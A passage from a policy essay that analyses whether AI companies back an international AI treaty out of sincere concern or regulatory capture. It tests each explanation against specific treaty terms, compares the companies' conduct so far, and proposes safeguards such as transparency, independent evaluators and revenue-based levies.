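| Who pays evaluators | Equal fees for every developer | Each company hires its own | A common fund, with evaluators assigned by the agency |
| Stricter national law | No objection if it hurts rivals more | The treaty overrides it | The treaty is a minimum |
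| Technical annexes | Company staff write them around their own methods | Company staff keep them vague and hard to change | Companies supply data, and independent staff write and update them |

When a treaty sets thresholds for which models it covers, the cutoff date can matter more than the technical limit. If it exempted every model released before 2027, the leading companies could go on selling theirs while each newcomer paid for certification. A company trying to keep out competitors would want that exemption, while one that wanted weak rules would prefer to raise the threshold for everyone. Someone afraid of the technology would have no reason to exempt an old model that is as dangerous as a new one.

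All three kinds of company could want **certification**, so support alone tells us little, but they would want different details. An international certificate could replace national rules, much as OpenAI wanted the European code of practice to do in California. Whether that weakened regulation would depend on how hard the certificate was to get. A company that wanted to exclude rivals would want it to be very hard to get, but would expect to be on the committee that issued it.

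For **open-weight models**, the trigger for the restriction helps distinguish the explanations. A treaty could forbid publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or only models that fail a test for help with biological weapons. The compute limit would remove competitors whether or not their models were dangerous. But a frightened company might also ask for that limit, arguing that tests miss things and nobody can recall published weights, so this row is weaker evidence than it first appears.

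A treaty could cap how capable models get or how fast they improve, and the two caps affect a leading company in opposite ways. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability, a rival's scores 90, and both gain 5 points a month, so the rival is two months behind. If the treaty bans models that score above 110, the leader has to stop after two months, and the rival catches up two months later. If the treaty instead halves both companies' speed, the rival stays 10 points behind, but its lag grows from two months to four. A company that wanted to protect its position would therefore propose a limit on speed and resist a limit on capability.

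A leading company gains little commercially from **inspection** of its own sites. It has the most secrets to lose, and inspectors may find something that delays a product. It might accept some inspection in order to burden smaller rivals, but it would then want frequent visits for applicants and infrequent ones for established members. Corrosive capture predicts a treaty that relies on the company's own reports.

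How evaluators are paid determines both how independent they are and which companies can afford them. In an invented example, an inspectorate costs $200 million a year and covers five companies, four with revenue of $20 billion each and one with $200 million. Equal fees would be $40 million each, which is 0.2 percent of a large company's revenue and 20 percent of the small one's. A levy proportional to revenue would charge each large company about $49.9 million and the small one about $500,000. A large company that supports the levy is therefore accepting a bill about a quarter higher than it would pay under equal fees.

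A treaty's effect on **stricter national law** matters especially in the United States, because the Constitution ranks treaties above state law. If the Senate approved a mild AI treaty, companies could argue in court that it displaced the laws of California, New York and Illinois. They could also ask Congress to override those laws in the legislation implementing the treaty. Negotiators can prevent most of this with a clause that lets countries and their states pass stricter laws. Corrosive capture predicts that companies would try to remove that clause. A company trying to keep rivals out would mind it much less, since extra sets of rules burden small firms most.

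Finally, the **technical annexes** would define what counts as a frontier model, a serious incident or an adequate test. Few politicians will read them. Company engineers know the subject best, so their help with drafting isn't suspicious in itself, and even a sincere company may believe that nobody else could write the annexes properly. Better evidence of a company's motives is whether it lets somebody else make the final decision and whether the annex is easy to tighten afterwards.

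### Which terms tell the explanations apart?

General support for a treaty doesn't distinguish between the explanations. A company that fears AI wants worldwide rules because a national slowdown would leave foreign rivals racing. A company that wants to exclude competitors also wants them, because rules that apply only in the United States won't keep out Chinese developers such as Moonshot. Even corrosive capture, in which companies seek weaker regulation, is compatible with a vague treaty or an unfinished one.

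The override of national law separates corrosive capture from the other two explanations fairly well. Exemptions for existing models and equal fees separate entry-barrier capture from sincere concern. Caps on level and inspection of a company's own laboratories are the best tests because they fit neither form of capture well. A leading company would lose money and secrets under them, and its rivals would gain more than they lost.

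A company that has fallen behind would also welcome a cap, because it would stop the leader from advancing, and this weakens these tests somewhat. Acceptance is therefore most informative when it comes from the leading company.

The other objection is that a cap could benefit the whole industry by limiting competition on research spending. If two companies each spend $12 billion a year on research mainly to keep up with each other, a treaty that cut both to $6 billion would save them $12 billion a year together, and neither would lose customers. Publicly funded inspectors would then be enforcing the kind of cartel that Sacks warned about.

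The terms of a treaty can also help test whether a company wants limits on AI out of fear or for profit. A cartel would want to keep the money a cap saves its members and to stop newcomers from undermining the arrangement. A frightened company should accept the cap even if antitrust laws on prices still apply and governments tax the windfall, as Congress taxed the profits from scarce CFCs. If a company stopped supporting limits once they were no longer profitable, that would suggest profit was part of its motive.

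### How does the conduct so far compare?

There are no treaty negotiations to observe, so most of the evidence comes from domestic bills and public proposals. A company might behave differently in treaty talks than it did when California was debating its bills.

| Treaty term | Closest conduct so far | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and exemptions | Anthropic's June figures spare startups but cover well-funded entrants. OpenAI's capability limits have no starting figure. | Sincere concern or entry-barrier capture for Anthropic; too vague to judge for OpenAI |
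| Certification for market access | Altman wants access as leverage. Hassabis's reviews could become a condition of market access. | Sincere concern or entry-barrier capture |
| Open-weight models | OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic would allow them but test the strongest. | Evidence against entry-barrier capture for OpenAI and Google; unclear for Anthropic |
| Caps on the leaders | Anthropic asked for legal limits and delayed its own training by six weeks. OpenAI proposed limits that companies would agree on. | Sincere concern, more weakly for OpenAI |
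| On-site inspection | Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. Altman backed the plan that proposed them. | Sincere concern, more weakly for OpenAI |
| Who pays evaluators | Anthropic's October draft let companies pay their own. Hassabis wants an industry-funded body. | Corrosive capture for Anthropic's draft; unclear for Google |
| Stricter national law | OpenAI has sought relief from state laws since 2025. Anthropic wants a federal minimum, but its draft overrode some state laws. | Corrosive capture for OpenAI; mixed for Anthropic |
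| Technical annexes | Company heads offered the G7 a joint framework for setting standards. | Any of the three |

Anthropic does best on the two most informative terms. Its six-week delay and embedded evaluators are actions rather than requests, although the company can reverse both at any time, which a treaty wouldn't allow. Its November outline also combines the two kinds of cap, with a waiting period that limits speed and thresholds that limit the level of capability.

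OpenAI proposes a limit on level, which in theory is the harder kind of limit for a leader to accept. But if OpenAI expected to prove its safeguards before anyone else, the limit would hold back its rivals for longer than it held back OpenAI. Publishing a starting limit below what OpenAI could reach within a year would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presents the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a US-led global framework (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). A treaty based on those fairly mild laws would extend some useful duties to countries that have none. If it also barred countries from passing stricter laws, it would fix a mild standard in international law, which takes years to change.

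The companies' pitch to the G7 is harder to interpret. At the June summit in France, Altman told the leaders "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026)), but company heads there also proposed that governments share some oversight responsibilities with them through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society also take part and the results are enforceable. Altman may see no conflict, since governments can decide on rules that engineers helped to write. The annexes would show how he divides that work between governments and engineers.

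The companies have already signed one agreement, a voluntary accord to police themselves, which they accepted at the White House on 29 September, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). A voluntary accord fits the corrosive capture explanation best, but the administration opposes robust regulation and offered no other kind, so refusing it would have achieved nothing.

American opposition weakens all of this evidence. While the United States is blocking new institutions, a chief executive can call for one without much risk of getting it. Altman and Huang were at the September meeting where the United States made its case to the G20. A record of what they asked American officials for there would be better evidence than an article in the Financial Times. Amodei and Hassabis have Burnham's attention, and if they told him which inspections they would accept, that would be better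 evidence too.

### Safeguards that don't depend on motive

Negotiators will probably have to write the rules before anyone settles why the companies want them. Some precautions help whichever explanation is right. Wei and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, more transparency, better access for civil society, and procedural safeguards. Each of these has a drawback when applied to a treaty.

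Negotiators could publish every company's proposed wording within, say, two weeks, together with a list of meetings. Researchers could then trace a clause to whoever asked for it, which California's records for SB 53 don't allow. Sincere companies would lose little. But some submissions will describe how a model could help to make a weapon, and officials would have to remove those parts, which would give companies an excuse to call other material dangerous to keep it secret. Lobbyists would also put less in writing and say more in private.

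A treaty secretariat needs independent technical staff who can tell a company that its test is useless. If it employed 100 specialists at $500,000 each, their pay would come to $50 million a year. At $150,000 each it would come to $15 million, but the best would soon leave for the companies they had been checking. Governments could ban such moves for two years, though the ban would also put off good applicants. Britain has a head start with its AI Security Institute, which Burnham has offered to open to other countries.

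A treaty could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate by funding evaluations through a levy based on company revenue and having the secretariat assign evaluators at random from a qualified pool. Companies could then no longer reward lenient evaluators with more work. But the assigned evaluator would sometimes know less about the model than one the company had picked, and would spend the first weeks of each visit learning how things work. Companies would also have to share secrets with evaluators they hadn't chosen, so the treaty would need penalties for leaks.

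**Smaller developers and civil society should have a seat at the talks.** Smaller developers would notice a fixed fee or a recall duty that ruins open-weight developers, and campaigners would notice a clause that lets a company evaluate itself. Most can't afford to send engineers to a year of meetings, so governments would have to pay their expenses. Adding participants makes talks slower and secrets harder to keep. The new participants would also bring their own interests. A startup may speak for the venture firm that funds it, and a safety group may depend on donors who own part of Anthropic, so everyone with a seat should have to disclose who funds them.

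Under the Montreal Protocol, members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts to a chemical they already control, without ratifying a new treaty. A similar rule for the annexes of an AI treaty would make a weak first version less harmful. It would also give a lot of power to whichever countries controlled the vote, and many American senators would object to duties that the Senate had never approved. Countries would more easily agree to let each other pass stricter laws at home, but developers would then have to follow several sets of rules, which would be hardest for the smallest developers.
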